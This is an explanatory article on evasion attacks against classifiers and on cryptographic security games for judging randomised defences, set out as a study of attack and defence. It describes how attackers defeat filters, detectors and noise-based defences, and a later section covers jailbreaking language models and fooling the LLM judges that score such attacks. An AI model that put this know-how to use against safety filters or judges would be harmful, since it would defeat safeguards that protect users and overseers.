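# Unpredictability of successful adversarial examples and cryptographic security models for evasion attacks

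## Evasion attacks and how cryptography defines security

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, emails or files, into a fixed set of classes. In an evasion attack, an attacker slightly alters an input that a trained classifier labels correctly, so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker does not change the training data or the program. A malware author may want a scanner to pass a malicious file as harmless, and someone posting a forbidden picture may want an automatic filter to let it through. Such attacks have been studied since at least 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that neural networks good at recognising images failed when the images were changed in ways a person can barely see.

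Most defences aim to make the classifier err less often. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) also wanted to stop attackers from predicting which altered inputs would succeed. They tried to do this by adding random noise to every pixel of an image before classifying it. They stated the attacker's task as a security game, which is how cryptographers define what "secure" means.

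### Adversarial examples

Write f(x) for the true class of an input x, and C(x) for the label that the classifier C outputs. Suppose that C labels x correctly, so that C(x) = f(x) = y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold together:

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε: the distortion, meaning the distance between the original and the altered input, stays within a budget ε;
- f(x′) = y: the true class is still y;
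- C(x′) ≠ y: the classifier's label is wrong.

The last condition describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that label. For example, making a classifier read a handwritten 7 as a 1 is harder than making it read the 7 as anything but a 7.

For images, researchers usually measure distance in one of three ways. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. For example, in a grey image of three by three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, one attacker might shift all nine pixels by 0.1, while another shifts only one pixel by 0.3.

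| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pixels by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One pixel by 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two alterations are equally large in L2 distance, but an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the uniform shift, and an L0 budget of 1 allows only the single-pixel change. For the same shift in every pixel, L2 distance also grows with the size of the image. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, so shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8. A claim that a classifier withstands distortion "up to ε" therefore means little unless it specifies the distance measure and the images.

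The condition on the true class is the hardest to handle because no program computes f. Researchers therefore choose ε small enough that they can assume f(x′) = y. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objects that real attackers seldom face such a limit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and viewers will tolerate the result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) grants that the small-distortion setting is highly limited, but argues that a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is a good reason to use small distortions to refute a defence, but no comparable reason to trust a defence that survives them.

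An attacker who has the network's parameters can find a suitable alteration by computing the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with a small change in each pixel, and then shifting the pixels in the direction that raises the error. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute model for the same task, build adversarial examples against it and submit them to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that inputs that fool one model also fool another. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, gives transfer as the reason an attacker who can only query a model needs relatively little information about it.

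So far C has been deterministic: the same input always receives the same label. A randomised classifier also uses random values, so it may give the same input different labels. Suppose a classifier adds fresh noise to every image and mislabels a certain x′ in 30 of every 100 draws of the noise. Then x′ has a success probability of 0.3, and whether it is an adversarial example has no yes-or-no answer. Sharad and colleagues observed that, for this reason, one can no longer simply count the wrong labels on a fixed set of adversarial examples. Any definition of security for such a classifier has to account for probability, as cryptographic definitions do.

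### What a cryptographic definition contains

Message authentication is a convenient example. A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that turns a message M and a secret key K into a short string called the tag, T = MAC_K(M). Suppose a bank branch and its head office share K. The branch sends a payment order with its tag. Head office recomputes the tag from the order and K, and rejects the order if the tags differ. The attacker, who lacks K, wants head office to accept an order that the branch never sent.

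Bellare and Rogaway, in their course chapter *Message Authentication*, turn this into a game:

1. The game starts with a random choice of K, which the attacker does not see.
2. The attacker may send any message to a tag oracle, an interface that returns the correct tag and nothing else.
3. The attacker may send any pair (M, T) to a verification oracle, which answers only whether T is the right tag for M.
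4. The attacker wins if the verification oracle accepts a pair whose message the attacker had not already sent to the tag oracle.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning, over the random choice of the key and whatever random choices the attacker makes.

The tag oracle lets the attacker have any message authenticated, which few real attackers can do. Bellare and Rogaway defend this assumption with the example of a relay that tags whatever outsiders ask it to forward, which would give an attacker this power. They also argue that a designer who does not know how others will use a scheme should err towards assuming a stronger attacker. The winning condition favours the attacker too, who need not recover the key and can win with a forged message that is gibberish.

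The condition in step 4 is a freshness rule. Without it, any attacker could win by requesting the tag for a message and sending both back. Replaying a genuine order to pay $1,000 can do damage, but Bellare and Rogaway leave replays to a separate mechanism, in which the receiver records what has arrived. EV-CSA, the evasion game of Sharad and colleagues, needs a similar rule because an attacker with one successful image could otherwise resubmit it repeatedly with trivial changes.

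A game only measures how well one attacker does. The definition of security adds a bound over all of them. In lecture notes from George Mason University, a MAC counts as unforgeable if, for every attacker whose running time is polynomial in the key length n, the probability of winning is at most negl(n), a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n. Slides from Verimag, a French computer-science laboratory, express the bound in concrete terms, as the largest advantage that any attacker can reach with at most q queries and running time t:

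Adv(q, t) = max over all such attackers A of Adv(A)

Bellare and Rogaway analyze two flawed MACs that show why the words "every attacker" matter in the definition of security. Both MACs use a keyed function F_K that scrambles one block of data at a time. The simpler one applies F_K to each block of the message and combines the results by exclusive-or (⊕), a bitwise operation that gives all zeros when a string is combined with itself. An attacker can therefore submit a message made of the same block twice, with a tag of all zeros, and win every time without having seen a genuine tag. The attacker can also swap the blocks of a genuine two-block message and reuse its tag, since the order of the blocks does not affect the tag.

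The obvious repair is to attach its position number to each block before scrambling it. Both attacks now fail, and a designer who tested the repaired MAC only against them would be satisfied. But an attacker can ask for the tags of three related two-block messages, A₁A₂, A₁B₂ and B₁A₂, and combine them. Everything cancels except the parts that belong to a fourth message:

MAC(A₁A₂) ⊕ MAC(A₁B₂) ⊕ MAC(B₁A₂) = MAC(B₁B₂)

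The attacker never requested the tag of B₁B₂, so this is a valid forgery, and it succeeds with probability 1. The same would be true if F_K were a perfectly random function. The flaw is in how the MAC uses F_K, so testing F_K alone could not have revealed it.

### Public methods, secret keys and reductions

In the forgery game, the attacker knows everything about the MAC except K. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that an encryption method "must not require secrecy" (as translated in the textbook Joy of Cryptography) and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing inconvenience. According to course notes from Rutgers University, his reasons were practical. Methods leak through publication, captured instructions, stolen equipment or employees who change sides, and after a leak a key is much easier to replace than a method.

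Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to classifiers. They wrote that anyone evaluating a defence should assume that the attacker fully knows how it works, though the defender may keep a small secret that meets certain conditions. The defence may draw fresh random values at test time, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. If a defence adds noise, for example, the particular noise values may stay hidden, but the evaluator should assume the attacker knows that the defence adds noise and how much.

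Computers usually obtain such values from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. The definition is limited to efficient algorithms because, as Rosulek (2019) points out in *Pseudorandom Generators*, the output cannot be truly uniform. A generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, and an attacker with unlimited time could list them all. Anyone who learns the seed can also recompute the whole output, so keeping thousands of noise values secret depends on keeping the seed secret. Sharad and colleagues' defence picks a new seed for each image.

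A security proof must cover every efficient attacker, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers prove security by reduction, which means showing how to turn any successful attack on the system into a solution to a simpler problem that they already assume is hard. For MACs, this problem can be recognising a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. Let F be such a function, and let the tag of M be F_K(M), a string of τ bits.

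Suppose that an attacker A can forge these tags. Bellare and Rogaway build from A a second algorithm, B, which has access to some unknown function and has to decide whether it is F_K or a truly random one. B runs A, answers all of A's queries by consulting the unknown function, and decides for F_K if A manages a forgery. If the function is in fact F_K, then A is playing its ordinary game and forges as often as it always does. If the function is random, A can only guess the tag of a new message, with a chance of 1 in 2^τ per attempt, or at most q_v/2^τ over q_v attempts. The difference between the two cases is B's advantage at telling the functions apart, and so

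Adv_MAC(A) ≤ Adv_PRF(B) + q_v/2^τ

With 128-bit tags and 2⁵⁰ attempts, the last term is about 3 in 10²⁴. B makes only as many queries as A and takes as long. So if A forges with noticeable probability, B distinguishes F from a random function with nearly the same probability, which contradicts the assumption about F. The guarantee depends on that assumption, but it covers both known and unknown attacks.

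### Why researchers on defences borrowed this form

Most defences against adversarial examples in the 2010s were supported by test results rather than the bounds a cryptographer would have wanted. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that other researchers had quickly refuted most of the published defences, and they attributed much of the problem to poor testing. Proposers commonly ran existing attacks with their default settings, although the inventors of those attacks had tuned them to earlier defences. Some defences, for instance, distort the network's gradients, which misleads attacks that follow the gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the distortion can recover useful gradients by querying the model or by choosing a different measure of error.

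Detectors also failed. Any fixed method of making adversarial examples produces inputs with some statistical pattern, which a defender can learn to spot after seeing enough of them. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this works only if the attacker has to move first. Once the attacker can study the detector before choosing a method, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn, and in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of the published detectors. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules about the order of moves might have prevented this "cycle of falsification".

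There is also a plain statistical obstacle. To estimate how often a classifier errs on ordinary images, a few hundred random samples will do. Robustness concerns the worst input within the budget, and Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of it as the average over ordinary inputs of the greatest loss that any permitted alteration can cause:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(C(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) < ε ]

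Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. For realistic networks, computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, and random sampling is a poor substitute. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million such trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

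Like the designer who repaired the first MAC, the defenders had tested their work against attacks already known. They wanted to claim that no attack within the rules succeeds, but a list of failed attacks cannot establish that. Sharad and colleagues began from the same back-and-forth between attacks and defences. They concluded that one must first specify what the attacker knows, and they adopted the game form from cryptography to do so. Stating the rules is useful even without a proof, because others can refute a claim that specifies the attacker, the budget and the winning condition.

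The security game is much easier to adapt to evasion attacks than the bound is. The MAC proof works because an attacker who could forge tags could also distinguish F from a random function, which cryptographers have independent reasons to believe is hard. An ordinary trained network has no obvious hard problem that could play the same role. Unless a defence adds one, for instance by building a secret key into the classifier, researchers who have defined the game still have to test the defence against one attack at a time.

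## A security game for evasion attacks

In the evasion under chosen-sample attacks (EV-CSA) game, the attacker receives a set of ordinary images, alters some of them and submits the results. The score is the share of submitted images that the classifier mislabels. Sharad and colleagues published the game in December 2018, revised their paper in May 2019 and presented it at a conference in October 2020. The rules changed between the 2018 and 2020 versions, and some of the changes affect what counts as a successful attack.

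### The rules

The steps below describe a targeted attack in the 2020 version. C is the classifier, A is the attacker, and X is a set of labelled images, such as the MNIST test images.

1. Two counters start at zero, q for submissions and n for successes. A list of submitted pairs starts empty.
2. A receives the distortion budget ε, the number N of samples to submit, a description of the classifier, written ⟨C⟩, and the set X.
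3. A may send any image to the Classify oracle, which runs C on it and returns the label.
4. A may send a starting image x, an altered image x′ and a target label t to the Attack oracle. If q has already reached N, the game ends. If A has already submitted an altered version of x, the oracle refuses another.
5. Otherwise the oracle adds 1 to q, records the pair (x, x′) and runs C on x′. It adds 1 to n if C(x′) = t and d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A receives no reply.
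6. The game outputs the success rate, n/N.

For an untargeted attack, A leaves out t, and the test on the label in step 5 becomes C(x′) ≠ C(x).

N can be any number from 1 up to the size of X, and the right choice depends on what the classifier protects. N = 1 suits a face-recognition lock that shuts down after one failure, while a spam filter that faces thousands of attempts calls for a much larger N. The Classify oracle has no counter, so A can query it without limit. Real services can restrict queries, so the game may give the attacker more power than it would have in practice, as the forgery game does with its tag oracle.

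The game uses the Attack oracle to count A's successes, though Sharad and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker has anything like it. The game would not need the oracle for a deterministic classifier, because A could hand over a list of N images and anyone who ran C on them would get the same count. A randomised classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples, so the count has to refer to one particular run of C on each image, which the oracle performs when A submits the image. The success rate is therefore a random variable and can differ each time the same attacker plays.

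### A game with three samples

Let N = 3, and let the attacker start from a handwritten 7, a 1 and a 4. The attack is untargeted, and the classifier always labels the three original images correctly.

Against a deterministic classifier, the attacker tests alterations with the Classify oracle. It finds an altered 7 that is classified as a 1 and an altered 1 that is classified as a 7, but nothing within the budget that works for the 4. It submits the two successes and its best attempt at the 4. This makes q 3 and n 2, so the game outputs 2/3. The attacker knows this result before making any submissions, and replaying the same submissions gives 2/3 again.

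If the classifier now adds fresh noise to every image, and the three altered images have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected success rate is their average, 0.6. But in a single game, the attacker has a 2.8 per cent chance of no successes, 30.6 per cent of one, 50.4 per cent of two and 16.2 per cent of three.

The 2018 version reduces such a distribution to one number by fixing a threshold τ and defining the attacker's advantage as the probability of reaching it:

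Adv = Pr[n/N ≥ τ]

| Threshold τ | Advantage, deterministic classifier | Advantage, randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.972 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.666 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.162 |

On average, the noise helps slightly, lowering the attack success rate from 0.67 to 0.6. An attacker who needs two successes out of three used to win every game and now loses a third of them. But the noise helps an attacker who needs all three, who had no chance before and now wins about one game in six. Whether the randomised classifier is safer therefore depends on τ.

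### When a defence counts as effective

Write C^d for the classifier C with a defence d added. The 2018 version attached a number to the claim that d works, calling a defence ρ-effective against a given attack. The 2020 version dropped the number. There, d is effective against an attack A if either of two conditions holds:

- succ(C^d) ≪ succ(C) at the same budget ε, meaning that A's success rate is much smaller with the defence than without it;
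- succ(C^d) at budget ε_d equals succ(C) at budget ε, with ε_d ≫ ε, meaning that A needs a much larger distortion to do equally well.

Neither condition defines "much", so two readers can look at the same measurements and disagree about whether a defence is effective. The success rate of a randomised classifier is also a random variable, so the comparison needs an average or a threshold to be well defined. Under the distortion condition, a defence can qualify as effective without hindering the attacker in practice, because an image altered three times as strongly as before may still look unchanged to a person.

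### What the changes of rule allow and forbid

The 2018 Attack oracle rejected only exact repeats, so an attacker could bring n/N to 1 against a deterministic classifier by submitting trivial variants of one successful image. Sharad and colleagues prevented this in 2020 by allowing only one attempt per starting image.

The stricter rule also excludes repeated attempts with the same image, which real attackers make. If a filter blocks a forbidden picture, the attacker can alter it again and repost it. If each version independently has a 0.3 probability of getting through, the probability that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The 2018 rules can represent this attacker, with N = 5 and τ = 1/5, but the 2020 rules measure only how many different images an attacker can get past the classifier.

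The 2018 oracle also returned the classifier's label, while the 2020 oracle returns nothing. This change has limited effect because the attacker can get a label for the same image from Classify. Neither version forbids testing a sample there before submitting it, whereas the freshness rule of the forgery game bars the equivalent move. In EV-CSA, an attacker facing a deterministic classifier can test every sample and submit only those that work. A randomised classifier draws new noise for the submission, so success in testing is evidence that the submission will succeed but doesn't guarantee it. The idea of unpredictability starts from this difference between deterministic and randomised classifiers.

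The most important change is in which label the oracle compares with the classifier's output. In 2018 the oracle compared C(x′) with the true class f(x′), which no program can compute. The 2020 oracle needs only the target label or the classifier's own label for the original image, so a program can run the whole game. This change makes a distortion check essential. Without one, an attacker who wants the label 1 could replace the picture of a 7 with a genuine picture of a 1. The 2020 comparison alone would count this as a success, whereas the 2018 comparison would not, because the classifier has labelled the new picture correctly.

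Comparing the classifier with itself has side effects in the untargeted game. If a deterministic classifier labels the original 7 as a 1, an alteration that makes it label the image correctly counts as a successful attack. A randomised classifier can lose to an attacker who changes nothing. If it classifies a certain 7 correctly in 90 per cent of draws and as a 1 in the other 10 per cent, two independent draws disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so submitting the unaltered image succeeds 18 per cent of the time.

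The pseudocode for the 2020 game omits two conditions that appear in the surrounding text and that any implementation needs. The starting image x must come from X, or an attacker could get around the limit of one attempt by changing a pixel in both x and x′. The target label must also differ from the true class, or the attacker could win by submitting an unaltered image of a 7 with the target "7".

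### What the attacker knows

EV-CSA represents different attackers by changing what ⟨C⟩ contains. A blackbox attacker receives only public information and must learn the rest through Classify. A whitebox attacker receives the network's parameters and full details of any defence, and gains nothing from Classify because it can run its own copy of the classifier. Graybox covers everything in between, though Sharad and colleagues use the term mainly for an attacker who knows the original network fully but does not know that a defence surrounds it.

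That attacker is defence-unaware. A draw-unaware attacker knows how the classifier adds noise and how much, and lacks only the noise values for a given query. Both have incomplete knowledge, so a claim that randomness resists "graybox attackers" could seem to cover both.

| Attacker | What ⟨C⟩ contains | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbox | Public information | The parameters, the defence and the random values |
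| Defence-unaware (graybox) | The network and its parameters | The defence and its random values |
| Draw-unaware (whitebox) | The network, its parameters and the full defence | Only the random values of each query |

In EV-CSA the draw-unaware attacker counts as whitebox. The description can include everything that exists before the query, but the classifier draws its noise afterwards, so a whitebox attacker that runs its own copy gets different noise from the Attack oracle's. A good result against defence-unaware attackers does not show how well a defence works against an attacker who knows about it, which is the attacker that Carlini and colleagues told evaluators to assume. The difference was large in Sharad and colleagues' tests, where whitebox attacks defeated every randomised defence they tried.

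In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) measured what an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has any defence. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, and the attacker could choose a defended or an undefended substitute model. Attacks worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, undefended substitutes cut the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended substitute did better than the undefended ones, but only by 4.6 points. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the corresponding gaps were 25.1 and 1.7 points.

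Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can gain by hiding whether it uses a defence. The finding applies only loosely to EV-CSA's defence-unaware attacker, who has the network's parameters and so does not need a substitute model. The secret is also weak, because there are only two possibilities and an attacker with many starting images can prepare half of the samples for each.

### Ranking attackers by their information

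Two of the same researchers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum, had earlier proposed a replacement for the three colours in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024). They represent each thing an attacker may know as an "information extraction oracle", an interface that supplies that knowledge on request. They sort these oracles into four categories, covering the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. One oracle ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently derive the second oracle's output from the first's. For example, parameters rank above scores, and scores above labels, because the network's parameters are enough to compute its scores for every class, and the highest score gives the label. Some kinds of knowledge can't be ranked against each other, such as the training data and the ability to query for labels, because each gives the attacker something the other does not.

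Within the defence category, an attacker may know the method and its settings, the method without its exact settings, or only a list of possible defences. These levels distinguish attackers that are all called "graybox". A defence-unaware attacker knows the model's parameters but nothing in the defence category. An attacker who knows that the classifier adds noise, but not how much, has more information, and one who also knows the amount has what Fenaux and Kerschbaum call full awareness. Their list has no separate entry for random values drawn at test time, so a draw-unaware attacker also counts as fully aware.

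None of the 83 attack papers from 2022 onwards in their survey used this last category, information about a defence. They explain that such information matters mainly for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against a particular defence. A defender who tests only with these ready-made attacks is therefore testing against attackers who know nothing about the defence, even if they have full access to the network.

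Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared how much different kinds of knowledge help, using results published by the attacks' inventors. On undefended ImageNet classifiers, an attack that used only output labels succeeded in 99.5 per cent of cases, while attacks that used the network's parameters succeeded in 95.6 to 100 per cent. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different distance measures. Still, it seems that unlimited access to something like the Classify oracle can be nearly as useful as the parameters when the classifier has no defence.

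Fenaux and Kerschbaum also wrote their own security game. The attacker prepares one image at a time and tests it with a distinguisher, a program that stands in for a human reviewer and tries to flag altered inputs. Once an image passes, the attacker sends it to the defender, whose own distinguisher may still reject it. The attacker wins if the image gets through and the classifier mislabels it. In place of EV-CSA's rate over N samples, this game measures ξ, the expected success over many plays, and compares it with ξ_b, the classifier's error rate on ordinary images:

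score = ξ² − ξ_b²

If a classifier mislabels 10 per cent of ordinary images and 60 per cent of altered ones, the score is 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35. An attacker who submits unchanged images scores zero, but could achieve a success rate of 18 per cent in EV-CSA's untargeted game. However, a single average discards information that τ preserves, such as the chance that all three samples succeed together.

### What the game lacks as a definition of security

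*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes cryptographic games that, like the forgery game, end in a win or a loss. EV-CSA outputs a rate, n/N, instead, but we can turn it into a win-or-lose game by setting a threshold τ and saying that the attacker wins if n/N ≥ τ.

The bound on the adversary's advantage is harder to supply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the cryptographic standard as "every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage". Both versions of Sharad and colleagues' definition call a defence effective against a named attack A. This allows two classifiers to be compared under the same attack and suits experiments, which can only test existing attacks. But a defence can be effective against A while another attack succeeds every time. It can even be effective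 mainly because A does not account for it, if A builds its samples for the unprotected classifier and the defence disturbs them. A stronger definition, which Sharad and colleagues did not give, would use the largest advantage of any attacker with a given amount of computing time.

EV-CSA also has no security parameter. In the forgery game, the designer can lengthen the key or the tag until a successful forgery is as unlikely as desired. For a classifier that adds noise, a longer seed for the random generator makes the noise harder to guess, but an altered image that is misclassified under 60 per cent of all noise patterns still succeeds 60 per cent of the time. More noise may lower that figure, but it also makes the classifier err on ordinary images, and with enough noise its answers are no better than guesses.

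A definition of robustness therefore also needs a condition on usefulness. A defence could make the classifier output "7" for every image. In the 2020 untargeted game, the attacker's success rate would then be zero, because C(x′) would never differ from C(x), and the defence would be effective against every attack that used to work. Under the 2018 comparison with the true class, it would fail on every image of another digit. Sharad and colleagues guard against such cases by measuring accuracy on ordinary images separately. Villa and colleagues formalise this separation with two games, one for "completeness", meaning the system behaves as expected when nobody attacks it, and one for security.

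### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Any security game needs a way to tell whether the attacker has won. In the forgery game, the verification oracle does this. EV-CSA instead assumes that a small enough distortion leaves the true class unchanged, which makes the attacker's success checkable but restricts the game to small changes.

Success is much harder to check with language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attempts to make a language model produce harmful text with older work on image classifiers, where an attacker could typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 and success meant a wrong label. An attacker can give a language model any prompt, so there is often no starting input x from which to measure a distance. Whether the answer is harmful depends on judgement, and people without expertise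 struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Asking the model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness, much as resubmitting an image with one changed pixel reveals none in EV-CSA.

Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. In EV-CSA, the judge's verdict would replace the test in step 5, and n would count verdicts instead of successes. Rando and colleagues describe three ways in which verdicts can differ from actual successes. First, many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. If 20 of 100 prompts get an answer and only 5 of the answers are harmful, the measured success rate is 0.20, but the real one is 0.05. Second, judges can be attacked too, so a prompt that defeats the model may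 also cause the judge to classify the harmful answer as safe. Third, a defence can use the same judge to block every answer it would flag, which makes the measured success rate zero by construction.

Villa and colleagues' formal model covers classifiers, chatbots and agents. They assume a predicate φ, a function that returns true or false, which decides whether an output is helpful and harmless, and they build their security game on it. They concede that for multi-purpose systems nobody can define correctness or usefulness as an algorithm. For example, an assistant asked "what is my next meeting?" could reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Their proofs hold for any φ, but an experimenter who wants to measure n/N still needs a φ that a person or a program can evaluate.

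The game can use a narrower goal that a program can check, such as making the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. This restores a definite winning condition, but a model can agree to help and then write nothing dangerous. Rando and colleagues accept loosely defined tests for demonstrating that a deployed system has a serious weakness. For scientific work on attacks and defences, they recommend formal subproblems, and they cite small distortions of images as an example of a restricted problem that can make results comparable.

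## What it means for the success of an attack to be unpredictable

An attacker who plays EV-CSA against a deterministic classifier can test each altered image in advance and know exactly which submissions will succeed. In the early versions of their paper, Sharad and colleagues argued that a secure defence should make it hard to predict whether an adversarial example will work, a property they called unpredictability. Its meaning depends on who is predicting, and they specified this differently in 2018 and 2019.

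### Two wordings and no separate definition

The December 2018 requirement was that no adaptive attacker with access to the system's parameters could tell which adversarial examples would succeed. This draw-unaware attacker lacks only the random values. The May 2019 requirement was only that an attacker who does not know the randomisation strategy could not tell which examples would succeed. "Strategy" most naturally means the way the classifier adds noise. If so, the claim no longer covers attackers who have read a description of the defence.

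The later wording is much weaker because it drops Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the method. A property that depends on keeping the method secret is of little use once someone publishes it, as Sharad and colleagues did.

The 2019 version says it formally defines unpredictability, but its equations define only the success rate, n/N, and the advantage, Pr[n/N ≥ τ]. Neither quantity involves a prediction, and the attacker in EV-CSA never has to say which of its submitted samples it expects to succeed. The paper treats a low advantage as the sign of unpredictability and does not define the term separately, although an early version says that the security model defines it "in a rigorous way".

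A separate definition would need a different game, in which the attacker submits an altered image and a guess at whether it will succeed. The game would then run the classifier once on the image, with fresh random values, and check the guess. Cryptographers already define random-looking bits in a similar way. In a 1984 paper that Sharad and colleagues cite in an early version, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali required that no efficient algorithm, after seeing the earlier bits of a sequence, could guess the next one with a probability noticeably above 1/2. By this standard, a defence against evasion attacks would be fully unpredictable only if every adversarial example succeeded about half the time, which no defender would want.

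By 2020 the meaning of "unpredictability" had changed again. The final version drops the advantage and uses unpredictability to explain why whitebox attacks took more steps against classifiers with noise, arguing that it is harder to find an alteration that works whatever the random values are. This describes how hard the search is. An attacker who has completed the search has an image that succeeds almost every time, and can predict its success with confidence.

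### The argument for unpredictability

The case for the property runs in three steps:

1. Defenders cannot remove all adversarial examples.
2. Against a deterministic classifier, an adversarial example that succeeds once succeeds for ever.
3. Success should therefore vary with random values that the attacker cannot see.

The evidence for step 1 is mostly the long record of refuted defences, which *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) also describes. In 2020, Sharad and colleagues made an exception for only one defence without a proof, adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. But they thought it would not withstand unknown attacks.

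Past failures to remove adversarial examples do not prove that removal is impossible, and for a single image it is sometimes possible. Certified defences come with a proof that no alteration of a given image within the budget ε can change its label. Sharad and colleagues list the drawbacks of these defences as of 2020. The proof covers only the images it has been computed for. In one certified defence that scaled to large images, accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped significantly as the budget grew. Amin Ghiasi and colleagues had also bypassed certified defences by exceeding the budget with changes that people did not notice. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some adversarial examples will remain, and the argument depends only on that. But a defender may still be able to remove many of them, and step 1 gives no reason to prefer unpredictability to doing so.

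Step 2 is true by definition, at least until the owner retrains the classifier or blocks that file. But a file that fails against a deterministic classifier will also keep failing, so the attacker gains nothing by sending it again. If the classifier uses fresh noise each time, the same file may succeed on a later attempt.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) gives a short proof of this by comparing two versions of the same classifier on one altered file. One version draws its noise once, when the owner installs it, and is deterministic afterwards. The other draws fresh noise for each query. On a single query, both mislabel the file with probability p. Over N queries, the version with fresh noise labels the file correctly every time with probability (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as N grows. For the version with fixed noise, this probability stays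 at 1 − p.

For p = 0.05 and N = 25, the numbers are:

| Outcome over 25 submissions | Noise fixed at installation | Fresh noise each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Probability of at least one success | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Probability of 25 successes | 0.05 | about 3 × 10⁻³³ |

The fresh noise leaves the average number of successes unchanged, but it makes at least one success likely and a long run of successes practically impossible. The 2023 paper concludes that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. This is true, on average over the possible fixed values, for an attacker who needs only one success, but an attacker who needs every submission to succeed does worse against fresh noise.

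The comparison also leaves out testing. Suppose the attacker has 100 such files and can query the classifier before the real attack. If the noise is fixed, five files will work on average, and the attacker can find them and use only those. But if the noise is fresh, no file is better than any other. Step 2 is therefore a concern when the attacker can test samples privately and reuse the ones that work, which EV-CSA's Classify oracle allows.

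*ADS-C* (2026) describes a different kind of defence that is deterministic for a related reason. It protects a classifier against someone who collects its outputs to train a copy. The defence distorts the outputs, always in the same way for a given input, because a user could otherwise repeat the query and average away the distortion. As a result, some inputs always receive a wrong label. The paper describes this as arguably better than inconsistent answers, and notes that finding these inputs would require the undistorted classifier. An evasion attacker has an easier task, since anyone who starts from a picture of a 7 can recognise a wrong label without help. Permanent errors are therefore more dangerous in evasion attacks. Averaging also works in evasion attacks, where repeated queries reveal p but not the next random value.

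This weakens step 3. An attacker can succeed without predicting the noise pattern. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even noise with only two possible values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ patterns, and nobody could guess the next one. But an altered image that fools the classifier under 95 per cent of the patterns can still be expected to succeed. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that an exponentially large space of random values may not make an attack exponentially harder, because an attacker can often build an example that works across a moderate number of draws and will then work on new ones too.

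The number of patterns also doesn't affect how hard it is to measure p. After k queries, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/k), which is at most 0.05 for 100 queries, whether the noise has a thousand possible patterns or 2⁷⁸⁴. Step 3 helps the defender only if the hidden values change the outcome often enough and in the defender's favor.

### Why unpredictable does not mean safe

Suppose that an attacker knows p for a certain altered image and has to guess whether the next submission will succeed. The best guess is "succeeds" if p is above 1/2 and "fails" if p is below it. The guess is right with probability

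max(p, 1 − p)

| Success probability p | Best guess | Probability that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | 1 |
| 0.05 | Fails | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | Succeeds | 0.95 |
| 1 | Succeeds | 1 |

The outcome of an attack that succeeds with probability p is most unpredictable at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95, the outcome is still random, but the attacker can predict it well and usually gets through. At p = 0, the attacker can predict the outcome perfectly, and the defender is safe.

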